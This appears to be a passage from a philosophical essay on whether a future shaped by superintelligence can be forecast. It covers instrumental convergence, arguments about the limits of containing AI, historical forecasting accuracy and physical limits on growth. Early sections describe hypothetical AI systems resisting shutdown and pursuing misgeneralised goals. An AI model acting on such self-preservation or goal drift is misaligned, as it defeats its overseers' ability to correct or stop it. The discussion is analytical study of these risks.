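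On one view, a utility function summarises what a system tends to do, so rabbits desire carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it is then circular to predict behaviour from goals, because you have to know the behaviour to know the goals. On another view, a system learns its goals in training, but then we can't be sure which goals it has learned. A robot trained to find the red square in a maze might have learned to prefer red floors, and if someone gives it red paint, it might paint the ground. On the remaining view, engineers write the utility function into the machine. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing this function would solve the problem, but they call this a "technological fantasy". The most promising systems learn by reducing an error score over their inputs and outputs, and have no other utility function written into them.

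The charge of circularity is too hasty. We learned that rabbits eat carrots by watching some rabbits, and we can use that to predict what other rabbits will eat. This is ordinary induction, but it might fail here. What a system did while people could watch and correct it may be a poor guide to what it will do when they no longer can, which is the same worry as the one about red paint. If people can reliably shape or discover a machine's goals, its makers' values become a guide to the future. For now, the chess argument gives only a conditional forecast: if we knew what a superintelligence was trying to bring about, we could expect it to succeed, within whatever limits apply to it.

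### Means that serve many ends

But we may be able to predict some of a system's behavior without knowing its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems with very different goals would tend to behave alike in some ways. They would try to improve themselves, keep their goals from changing, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. For example, a machine built only to play chess would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess while off.

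Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we can't work out what a mind wants from how clever it is. But some instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only because they help with something else, would be useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. His list is survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He warned that such an agent would still not be easy to predict, because it might pursue these goals in ways that had not occurred to us. As in the chess example, we could predict results, here more energy and better technology, without knowing how the agent would get them.

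Suppose one superintelligence wants to prove as many theorems as possible and another wants to make as many people as possible happy. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, both might spend their first century building power plants and computers. A forecaster who didn't know which had arrived could still make some good predictions about energy use. But the forecaster wouldn't know what the energy was for, and people living at the time would presumably care about that most.

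The convergence argument works best for goals that are large and have no end date. A system that wants only to check one proof by Friday has little use for a second power station. Defenders of convergence rightly reply that more computing power would make it a little surer of having checked the proof correctly, but that small gain is a weak reason to take risks or use many resources. The system also has no need to survive past Friday. Depending on its surroundings, an agent could seize resources, trade for them, or do its job well so that people give it more.

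The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked whether rationality alone would make some choices more likely than others if an agent's basic desires were picked at random. He found that the agent's choices would lean towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later on. He found no such lean towards the other things on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

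A small example shows where the bias towards later choices comes from. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to outcome C, or stay on and then choose between outcomes A and B. If its desires are random, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that it prefers to stay on is two in three. If staying on lets it choose among 99 outcomes instead of two, the chance is 99%. Staying on is therefore the better choice for most sets of desires, even though the agent doesn't value survival.

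But the size of the bias depends on how we count outcomes. If the 99 outcomes differ only in ways that the agent doesn't care about, such as the colour of a wall, they amount to a single outcome and the chance falls to one half. We met the same problem with energy use, where different ways of spreading the probability evenly gave very different forecasts. A real machine's goals also wouldn't be random. Its makers would train it towards some goals and away from others, and the resulting goals could be unusual, for better or worse. Assuming random desires makes sense if we know nothing about the machine, but a forecaster who knows how people built it can do better.

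Competition would give a different reason to expect growth. If many agents compete, those that seek resources may end up owning most of the resources, whatever the typical agent wants. Instrumental convergence is supposed to hold even for a single agent with no competitors.

### Endpoints and paths

Defenders of long-range claims about AI often say that endpoints are easier to predict than the paths to them, and critics complain that they don't support this. One common defence, that scientists can predict the climate in 2100 but not the weather two months from now, compares an average with a single day. Forecasts usually get worse further into the future. The climate in 2040 is generally easier to predict than the climate in 2100, and the weather in three days is easier to predict than the weather in ten.

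Some endpoints are easier to predict than the paths to them. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, and nobody can say when, but the chance that it remains after an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Similarly, chemists can often say what mixture a reaction will settle into, even when its intermediate stages pass too quickly to observe. In both cases we know of something that drives every path to the same end. Chess with an 800-point rating gap works the same way, because the stronger player steers back towards a win from almost any position the weaker player can bring about.

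So anyone who claims to know the endpoint has to explain what would lead the world there. If the explanation is a superintelligence's goal, we have to know that goal. If it is instrumental convergence, we can predict the path better than the endpoint. In the example of the two superintelligences, we could foresee the power plants but not what the machines would eventually do with them.

Critics also point out that a theory that correctly predicts an outcome usually predicts something about what happens on the way there. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can predict where it will be next month. Someone who correctly expected a new virus to infect millions of people within five months would have had a rough idea of how many it would infect within two. So we can reasonably ask what a good theory of where superintelligence leads predicts about earlier AI systems, and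 then check those predictions.

It is fair to ask a theory for predictions that can be checked early, but a correct theory may not offer any. Leonardo da Vinci thought people would be able to fly, because birds do. He was right, although he had little idea when or with what kind of machine, and nobody could have checked his claim for four centuries. But he was claiming only that human flight was possible. A claim that something will probably happen needs more support, and a theory that makes such a claim deserves less trust if it predicts nothing until the last moment.

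### Goldfish and general minds

Some people think the chess comparison makes the gap look too small, because a club player more or less understands what a champion is doing, even when the moves are surprising. Vinge instead compared humans to goldfish, which don't know that there is a game.

Hanson's answer was that people can reason abstractly about minds and goldfish can't. He regarded abstract thought as a threshold rather than a matter of degree, and thought our ancestors crossed it when they acquired general language. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express a wide range of claims and systems that can't. Even a fairly stupid computer program can be in the first group, though goldfish are not.

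The mathematical basis for this is the Church–Turing thesis, which states that a very simple kind of machine, given enough time and memory, can carry out any step-by-step procedure. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do everything that such a machine does. In the July 1998 thread, Damien Sullivan found it odd that people used the thesis to argue that a computer could be intelligent, and then assumed that the intelligent computer would do things that no such machine can do.

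In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a reply to Sullivan, Hanson (1998) argued that we can already imagine many kinds of possible minds, with different strengths and weaknesses, and ask when someone might build each kind and which kinds would do well. Working out how they would all interact would be very hard, but he saw this as the ordinary difficulty of forecasting. To reach Vinge's opposite conclusion, he argued, you have to believe that long before the world has built all these kinds of minds, it will begin to create minds that we can't imagine, and that these will be the important ones. You also have to believe that the sciences of mind have missed the big concepts because minds like ours can't grasp them. Hanson admitted that he had been "seduced by the apparent generality" of human language and computation. He thought that enough people with enough time could understand just about anything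 important.

By Hanson's standard, someone who spent 380 years on one second of Deep Blue's search would have understood it, but the game would have ended long before then. Adding more people doesn't always help. Four chimpanzees can't match one human thinker, although their combined brains are about as large as one of ours, and we don't know whether a million human researchers could match one mind of a higher order.

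Hanson also expected that if the new minds needed new concepts, someone could explain them to us, and he saw little reason to doubt that we could develop them ourselves. An explanation that comes after the machines arrive can't help anyone forecasting now, and we would have to trust whoever gave it. If we can develop the concepts ourselves, we could in principle do so before the machines arrive, but nobody knows whether we would.

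Vinge could answer this only with intuitions. Hanson quoted one in his message of 7 September 1998, that higher technologies might make possible "styles of cognition" radically different from ours, and granted that this could happen. In the 1993 essay, Vinge had asked what becomes of the self when pieces of it can be copied and merged, and when self-awareness can grow or shrink. Such changes are hard to imagine, but Vinge could describe them, and we can reason about a group whose members can copy and merge themselves. Vinge also admitted that several of his points depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, and in particular on analogies with distributed computer systems. He was therefore using assumptions about how superhumans work to argue that they are unknowable.

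In his reply to Nielsen, Vinge recalled having suggested that after the singularity, people might be able to attain any goal that a human can state and whose success can be measured objectively. He acknowledged in 1998 that Nielsen had some good examples of clear goals that would stay out of reach. Vinge also had a question for a human who attains all such goals: "So, what do you do after that, Human?" If his suggestion is nearly true, we can predict what would happen with almost any goal we know how to state, but not what would happen next.

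### What the insects get right

Finney (1998) argued from the example of butterflies, lice and cockroaches that we might still foresee something about a superintelligence, even if we are to it as a goldfish is to us. He judged an insect's model of the world by whether it works in the insect's own terms. A butterfly sorts the things it meets into categories such as flowers and threats, and it puts humans in the right one. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning about selection might likewise put posthumans in the right category.

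Finney's butterfly is a stronger example than his lice. Lice do well among us, but so do bacteria, which have no nervous system and can hardly predict anyone. Vinge agreed with Nielsen that humans have never dominated bacteria, which succeed because they are numerous and evolve quickly. So a creature can thrive alongside greater minds without predicting what they will do, and the success of lice isn't evidence that they can predict us. Vinge thought humans and superhumans might also coexist. Superhumans might prefer to live somewhere else, such as the surface of a neutron star, and we might mistake them for a force of nature. That would be good for us, but it wouldn't help us predict them.

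A butterfly also can't predict the effects of things it has no category for, such as pesticide. People have categories that butterflies lack, such as plans, resources and goals, but we can't rule out that something outside our own categories will matter as much to us as pesticide does to butterflies.

### Could the problem be insoluble?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further than any of the participants in 1998. They suspect a trade-off between a system's intelligence and its predictability, and that predicting a system more intelligent than we are may be impossible. This matters to them because making a machine safe requires predicting at least whether its behaviour will have acceptable outcomes.

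Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. According to Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, uses this result to show that no program can tell, for every AI system, whether the system is safe. A machine could take its input, run some arbitrary program on it, and start harming people if the program stops. To know whether this machine is safe, a checker would have to know whether the program stops, and no checker can always know that.

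This reasoning is correct, but it rules out very little. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it also shows no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will behave like a calculator, yet people still make reliable calculators. People only need to know about the machine in front of them, so they don't need a checker that works for every possible machine.

In what they call the self-prediction argument, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no one could predict with certainty whether a highly intelligent machine would do harm. Intelligent beings deliberate, that is, they weigh reasons for and against an action or a belief. The first premise is that no intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before deliberating, since if it could, it would not need to deliberate. The second is that if anyone had a method for predicting with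 certainty whether a machine would do harm, a sufficiently intelligent machine could use the method on itself. It follows that no such method can exist.

They defend the second premise in three steps. A method for predicting safety predicts the results of any deliberation that bears on safety. The method has to be simpler than the machine, because otherwise it might be an intelligent system that needs checking too. And a sufficiently intelligent machine can use anything much simpler than itself. They have no proof of the first premise and defend it as intuitively plausible. They say it doesn't conflict with determinism, because an outside observer with a perfect brain scan might predict what you will have for dinner, but you couldn't use the scan as a shortcut, since working through it would take far more effort than deciding.

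But the first premise is false for any feature that all the options share. A chess player left with only a king can be certain, before thinking about the next move, that no move will lead to a win. This prediction is far simpler than the player, who can use it and still decide where to put the king. In the same way, a machine could be certain that it will not do something beyond its power. So the argument applies only to forecasts about which of its real options a machine will choose. It can't rule out forecasts based on what the machine is able to do, however complicated its reasons are.

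Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that people often predict their own decisions with high probability. One of them can be fairly confident, without reflecting on it, of not having ice cream for dinner. The first premise would therefore be implausible if it said that nobody can predict their own deliberation even with high probability. They conclude that the argument applies to proofs that a machine is safe, but not to methods that give probabilities. Vinge's strong claim is about every kind of forecast, so an argument about certainty can't establish it.

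Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons for doubting that probabilities will be enough. First, the stakes are so high that they would want a provable margin of error, and nobody knows how to get one for systems of this kind. Second, they cite the good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby in 1970, which holds, roughly, that every good controller of a system must contain a model of that system. They infer that anything able to control a superintelligence would have to match its structure, and so would be at least as complex and perhaps as dangerous. But a model can be much simpler than the thing it models. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room with a model of the room that amounts to one number. How simple a model could be and still control a superintelligence is an open question, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the matter needs further discussion.

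They consider two other ways around the problem. Engineers might build a machine that can't run the checking method on itself, perhaps because it has no access to its own code. Or the checker might be more complex than the machine without being intelligent. They find neither promising, since nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that can't learn one simple thing, or whether a checker could be both complex and unintelligent.

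In the end they place the behaviour of systems more intelligent than we are behind "an epistemic event horizon", and they decline to give any probability that such systems will cause a catastrophe. But they add that their argument implies a catastrophe is more likely, because it means that current safety work does little to prevent one. It would be hard to hold both positions if we could predict nothing beyond the horizon, because calling a catastrophe more likely is already a forecast, though a vague one, about what lies there.

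## Unforeseen discoveries and the record of long-range forecasts

A second argument for opacity depends on future discoveries rather than on greater minds, so it would apply even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, used it against historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws from which social scientists can foretell its course. In a 1957 preface, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, Popper wrote that the main arguments of his book *The Poverty of Historicism* had shown only that historicism was "a poor method". He now thought he could refute it "for strictly logical reasons":

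1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We can't predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So we can't predict the future course of history.

The reason to believe premise 2 is that anyone who could work out today what scientists will discover next year would already have made the discovery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results, and inferred that no society can predict its own future knowledge. If he was right, a superintelligence couldn't foresee its own discoveries either.

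In *After Virtue* (1981), the Scottish moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When his companion asks what a wheel is, he describes one. By describing it, he has invented the wheel, so he can no longer predict its invention.

MacIntyre was attacking the authority of managers and officials who claim to know how to predict and control what people do. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* explains that he named four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The first is "radical conceptual innovation" like the wheel. The second is that people can't foresee some of their own decisions until they make them, which makes it hard to predict what a group will do. The third is that social life resembles a game in which players try to guess one another's moves while hiding their own. The fourth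 is accidents, such as a general's cold on the day of a battle, which can change what happens.

He accepted that some of social life is predictable. People keep timetables so that others can plan around them, more of us catch colds in winter, and snowstorms have causes that we partly understand. Snowstorms would follow the same physics after superintelligence, but human timetables might not matter much if people were no longer running things.

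MacIntyre had already argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that social scientists can't give scientific explanations, because what they study lacks the predictability such explanations require. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this, noting that it would rule out any social science. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's argument but held that many human events are unpredictable for a different reason. On Taylor's account, people's understanding of what they are doing is part of the event. For example, a crowd in a square is taking part in a revolution rather than a riot partly because its members think so. If Taylor is right, the world after superintelligence would be especially hard to forecast, because the new minds might understand what they do through concepts we lack.

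### What unforeseen discoveries rule out

MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could safely have predicted something vaguer, such as that people would one day find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them. He could have done this without knowing the solution, as long as he knew of the problem, of people who wanted to solve it, and of some reason to think they could. Leonardo's belief that people would fly was a forecast of this kind.

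Popper's premises therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. If we can't foresee new knowledge, we can't foresee the parts of history that depend on its content. Other parts may depend on it only slightly, or may depend on something we can foresee, such as whether anyone solves a certain problem. Popper was also concerned with scientific prediction of history's course, which requires much more than putting better than even odds on the right answer.

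Because of unforeseen discoveries, we can't predict which machines will supply energy a thousand years after superintelligence, or in which year someone will build them. Total energy use is uncertain too, since a new source could multiply it. An upper limit on energy use based on the speed of light is safe unless the physics is wrong, and we can judge how likely that is from how thoroughly physicists have tested it. A conditional forecast is safe if the link between the condition and the result doesn't depend on anything people have yet to discover.

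According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accepted conditional predictions and thought they were the kind scientists mostly make. Scientists can also make unconditional prophecies, such as the date of an eclipse, by combining conditional predictions with the knowledge that the conditions hold. But this works over long periods only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system comes close, because empty space separates it from other stars and the planets repeat their motions. Popper thought modern society was nothing like that, so our success in predicting eclipses is no reason to think we can predict revolutions.

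He also thought that historicists confused laws with trends. A law holds everywhere, while a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. This is a useful warning about AI, where many forecasts, including Vinge's, extend a curve of improving hardware. To trust the curve, we need to know what has kept it going and whether that will continue. Popper did not deny that trends exist or that observing them can be useful.

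Popper's argument gives no reason to expect foresight to fail suddenly at superintelligence, since people in every century have had unforeseen discoveries ahead of them. By itself it supports Hanson's fog better than Vinge's wall. It also applies only while there are discoveries left to make. Nobody knows whether superintelligent minds would eventually learn everything that makes a practical difference, but if they did, the distant future might be easier to foresee than the century before it.

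### A century in a decade

If unforeseen discoveries began to arrive much faster, they could come closer to setting a hard limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

To show what that would be like, they imagine all the developments from 1925 to 2025 happening within the decade after 1925. The first people walk on the Moon in the middle of 1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the administration would have taken a much riskier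 course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

The case for such a speed-up starts from growth rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could contribute as much. They estimate that the computing power available to run AI systems grows about 2.5 times a year, and that the cost of running a system of given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many equally able systems each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

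Suppose AI research effort one day equals human research effort. If both growth rates held for another year, AI would supply 25 times the original human effort, and the total would rise from twice that original effort to about 26 times, roughly a 13-fold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this estimate is probably too low, because the AI systems would also be getting cleverer.

But these growth rates are trends, so Popper's warning applies to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect the computing power used in the largest training runs to hit limits, such as the supply of electricity, after growing roughly another 10,000-fold, probably within a decade. Also, 13 times the research effort may not produce 13 times the progress, because researchers often have to wait for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains in drug development and particle physics than in mathematics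 or computer science. The main question to settle before accepting their figure is how much this waiting would slow progress overall.

If they are right, a ten-year forecast made at the start of such a decade would have to account for as many new technologies as a hundred-year forecast does today. It would still be easier than a hundred-year forecast in some respects, because most of the people alive at the start would still be living, and many laws and institutions would have changed only as fast as their usual schedules allow. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point by imagining that technology changes at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, which would leave people less time to understand each development.

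### How well people have forecast decades ahead

Whether people can foresee much over several decades is partly an empirical question, but the evidence is thin. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, researcher Luke Muehlhauser looked for lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more. He found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes, with supporters listing predictions that came true and skeptics listing famous failures.

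He wanted a systematic record instead, but found it hard to learn much from the past exercises because many of the forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong. For example, in 1964 forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. They also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which leaves it unclear whether a machine that does well on IQ tests but can do nothing else would count.

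Few of the forecasters said how confident they were, so nobody can check whether their confidence was justified. The forecasts usually had no baseline, such as the guesses of educated people at the time, so a good score could just mean that the questions were easy. Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check their forecasts later.

Other researchers had scored large collections of old technology forecasts, but Muehlhauser thought their studies had many of the same problems. He commissioned a follow-up from the researchers with the most transparent methods, but found that hard to learn from too. They had compared the forecasters' success with random guessing, and he wasn't convinced by their estimate of how well a random guesser would do. We therefore can't learn much about the forecasters' skill from the percentage of forecasts that came true.

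A few of the forecasts in the follow-up study were precise, and some of those were fairly accurate. In 1980, forecasters predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, and it reached about 6.1 billion. In 1972, others predicted 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2000, when the real figure was about 370. Neither group could have known what scientists would discover before 2000, but new knowledge had little time to change these totals, because many of the next generation's parents were already alive and many of the power stations that would burn coal and oil already existed.

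The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who questioned 13 forecasters in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. After both 25-year periods had ended, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The forecasters had estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away.

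Tetlock and his team chose things that change slowly, because they wanted forecasters to have a chance of being right. Over the 25 years, India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Counting both rounds of questions, that made 5 changes in 42 cases (12%). Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases (23%).

They used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Zero is therefore perfect. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers compared people with two mechanical rules. One always says that nothing will change. The other always gives the rate at which such changes turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the 25-year scores:

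| Forecaster | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing will change" | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| The true rate of change, known in hindsight | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Educated non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons had about half the error of the hindsight rule. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that later tested a bomb and 9% to the others, while the non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists spent about a minute on each country. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

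On borders, the specialists did no better than the non-specialists, and as forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than what makes a border move. The nuclear results also fit the limits of Popper's argument. People had known how to build atomic bombs since 1945, so the specialists had to foresee only who would use existing knowledge, not any new invention.

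The samples were small, with only 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to round down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros. The researchers acknowledge that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history." They present the result as a proof of concept, showing that some skill at forecasting 25 years ahead is possible but not that it is common.

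Tetlock and colleagues' question about nuclear war is a reason for more caution. In 1997, specialists put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and non-specialists at 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. The researchers conclude that a sudden disaster will always embarrass the best forecasters if they had thought it less likely than other people did. We can't tell from one run of history whether the specialists understood the risk better or were lucky.

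The arrival of superintelligence would be an event of this kind, with no past cases from which to estimate how often it happens. The world after it would also lack things that the successful forecasts relied on. The nuclear specialists could reason about how governments that feared their neighbours would respond to sanctions and alliances. Population forecasters could count on parents having children at roughly familiar rates. In every case that anyone has scored, people were forecasting what other people would do, so we can't use the scores to judge how forecasts would fare when greater minds are making the decisions.

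But the scores do help test for fog versus a wall, because they give a rough idea of how fast forecasts ordinarily get worse with distance. Between 5 years and 25, the nuclear specialists' error rose from 0.02 to 0.05, and the error on the border questions rose from 0.06 to 0.15. Some of this increase comes from the events themselves, because something unlikely to happen within 5 years has more chance of happening within 25.

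Tetlock and colleagues extended their error curves and found that the border forecasts would become no better than a coin flip just after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts would still be well ahead of a coin flip after 100. If a century of technological progress in a decade made borders change ten times as fast, the border forecasts would reach that point in a little over five years. This estimate is rough because it relies on a long extrapolation from three points, and borders may not speed up along with technology.

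Risks would also add up faster. An event with a 1% chance each year has about a 10% chance of happening within ten years and a 63% chance within a hundred. If the risk came from new technology, and a hundred years' worth of technology arrived in ten, the chance for that decade would be closer to 63%. Tetlock's forecasters tended to raise their estimates too little as the forecast period grew longer. People used to thinking of ten years as a short time might make a larger version of this mistake.

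### Forecasts about AI, and Vinge's own

Forecasters of AI have been wrong in both directions. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine too soon, but more recently experts have tended to be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute said that recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

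Benchmark results should be among the easier things to forecast about AI, because the tests are precise and researchers run them often. Forecasting how systems with those scores will affect an economy or a government is presumably harder. Experts who forecast benchmarks can also raise their next forecast after seeing the results, an advantage that people forecasting the world after superintelligence don't have.

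We can check some of Vinge's own predictions. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. The speed of individual processors did stall at about that time. But engineers kept adding more processors that work side by side, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used in notable AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. So hardware performance has not leveled off in the way that matters for AI.

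In 1998, Vinge gave a more specific test. He imagined a future in which nobody builds a human-level machine because large software projects keep failing. He attributed the failures to "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold gain in hardware brings the same small improvement. He would bet on this future if programmers kept using deterministic methods, but he thought the world was probably heading for the singularity if the builders of very powerful systems turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches". He guessed that within ten or fifteen years, animal or biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems.

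This is his best prediction. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are large webs of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. Engineers train such a network on examples until it performs well, instead of writing out its rules, and then have to study it to find out how it works. It may give different answers to the same question. A 2025 Anthropic paper on the inner workings of one of the company's models is titled *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Vinge also expected people to accept this unpredictability in systems that lives depend on, and driverless taxis that use neural networks now carry passengers.

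His timing was a little early, since ten or fifteen years from 1998 runs from 2008 to 2013, and neural networks only began to win the main image-recognition contests in 2012. It helped that they were already an established field of research in 1998, so he had to foresee the success of an existing idea rather than think of a new one. Nobody has yet confirmed the other half of his claim, that such methods lead to the singularity. He called this part of his reasoning "more-than-usually-errant speculation".

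Vinge's other symptom of an approaching singularity was unemployment. In 1993 he wrote that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, finally bringing the true technological unemployment that had long been predicted. In 1998 he added that the unemployment had to be persistent, and that jobs moving from one sector to another wouldn't count. So far this hasn't happened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That may be an early sign of what Vinge meant, or those workers may find jobs elsewhere, and it could take years to tell which.

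Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. The forecast hasn't failed yet, since no such intelligence arrived before 2005 and 2030 hasn't ended. If 2030 ends without one, we will know that Vinge was wrong, but not how badly, because he gave no probability.

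## Physical limits on any future civilisation

Forecasts based on physical law avoid the two main arguments for opacity. They hold whatever a superintelligence wants and whatever it invents, unless physicists are wrong about the laws. Most of these forecasts only rule things out, but with some arithmetic about growth we can also estimate how long a civilisation could keep growing in the same way.

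Nielsen argued in his 1998 commentary that we can learn a great deal about the limits of future technologies without knowing what the technologies will be. One of his examples was Einstein's special theory of relativity, which implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Nobody has found evidence of either, and Nielsen concluded that faster-than-light communication is very likely impossible, even for a dominant AI. The proof that no machine can copy unknown quantum states establishes a similar limit, since it covers machines that nobody has thought of yet.

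The speed of light also affects how a large civilisation could be organised. A signal takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit and about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. A central authority would therefore hear of a rebellion on the far side of the Galaxy about 100,000 years after it broke out. It could build its rules into the settlers before they left, but it could not govern them from day to day.

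### Thirteen doublings and forty-four

People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The sunlight that strikes the Earth carries about 8,600 times as much power, and the Sun's whole output is about 19 trillion times as much. Compound growth covers these ratios quickly, because 13 doublings multiply a quantity by about 8,200 and 44 doublings by about 18 trillion.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, point out that the time left depends mainly on the growth rate. World energy use grew by about 2.1% a year from 1964 to 2024. They put the recent growth of AI's power demand at about 15% a year, though AI still uses only a small share of the world's electricity. From their figures, we can work out how long energy use would take to reach each level:

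| Growth in energy use | Doubling time | Matches all sunlight striking Earth | Matches the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69 years | 900 years | 3,100 years |
| 2.1% a year | 32 years | 420 years | 1,400 years |
| 15% a year | 4.6 years | 60 years | 200 years |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 13 years | 44 years |

If superintelligence made growth much faster, these limits would matter sooner. At today's growth rate, energy use would take about fifty generations to reach the Sun's output. If it doubled every year, it could get there within a single lifetime.

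Other sources of energy don't change these limits much. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans, a fuel for nuclear fusion, holds enough energy to last about 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. If use kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would last about 940 years.

A civilisation could in principle exceed the Sun's output by extracting energy from matter faster than the Sun does. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a typical star turns less than a tenth of one percent of its mass into energy over its lifetime. But even if engineers could convert the Sun's entire mass into energy, the supply would run out in less than 2,700 years if energy use grew by 2.1% a year.

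To keep growing after that, a civilisation would need other stars, and the speed of light limits how fast it could reach them. If stars are spread evenly, the number within a given distance grows with the cube of that distance, so a 1% increase in distance adds about 3% more stars. For resources to grow by 2.1% a year, the radius of the settled region therefore has to grow by 0.7% a year. At a radius of about 140 light years, 0.7% is one light year, so the edge is moving at the speed of light and exponential growth at that rate can't continue. At 15% a year, it has to stop at a radius of 20 light years.

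From then on, resources can grow at most with the cube of time. Each doubling requires the radius to increase by about 26%, which takes at least 260 years for a civilisation with a radius of 1,000 light years and at least 260,000 years for one with a radius of a million. Actual growth would be slower, because our galaxy is a thin disc with a lot of nearly empty space around it.

Any future civilisation can reach only a finite amount of matter, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up and carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Sandberg and his co-authors estimate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could eventually reach matter that is now about 4 billion light years away, and that probes at 99% of the speed of light could reach matter 13 billion light years away. The faster probes would reach about 36 times as much mass.

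We can therefore forecast fairly confidently that if energy use keeps growing at anything like its present rate, the growth will end within a few thousand years, no matter who or what is in charge. Wealth could grow for longer if people or machines got more out of each unit of energy, so we also need to ask how much more they could get.

### Waste heat

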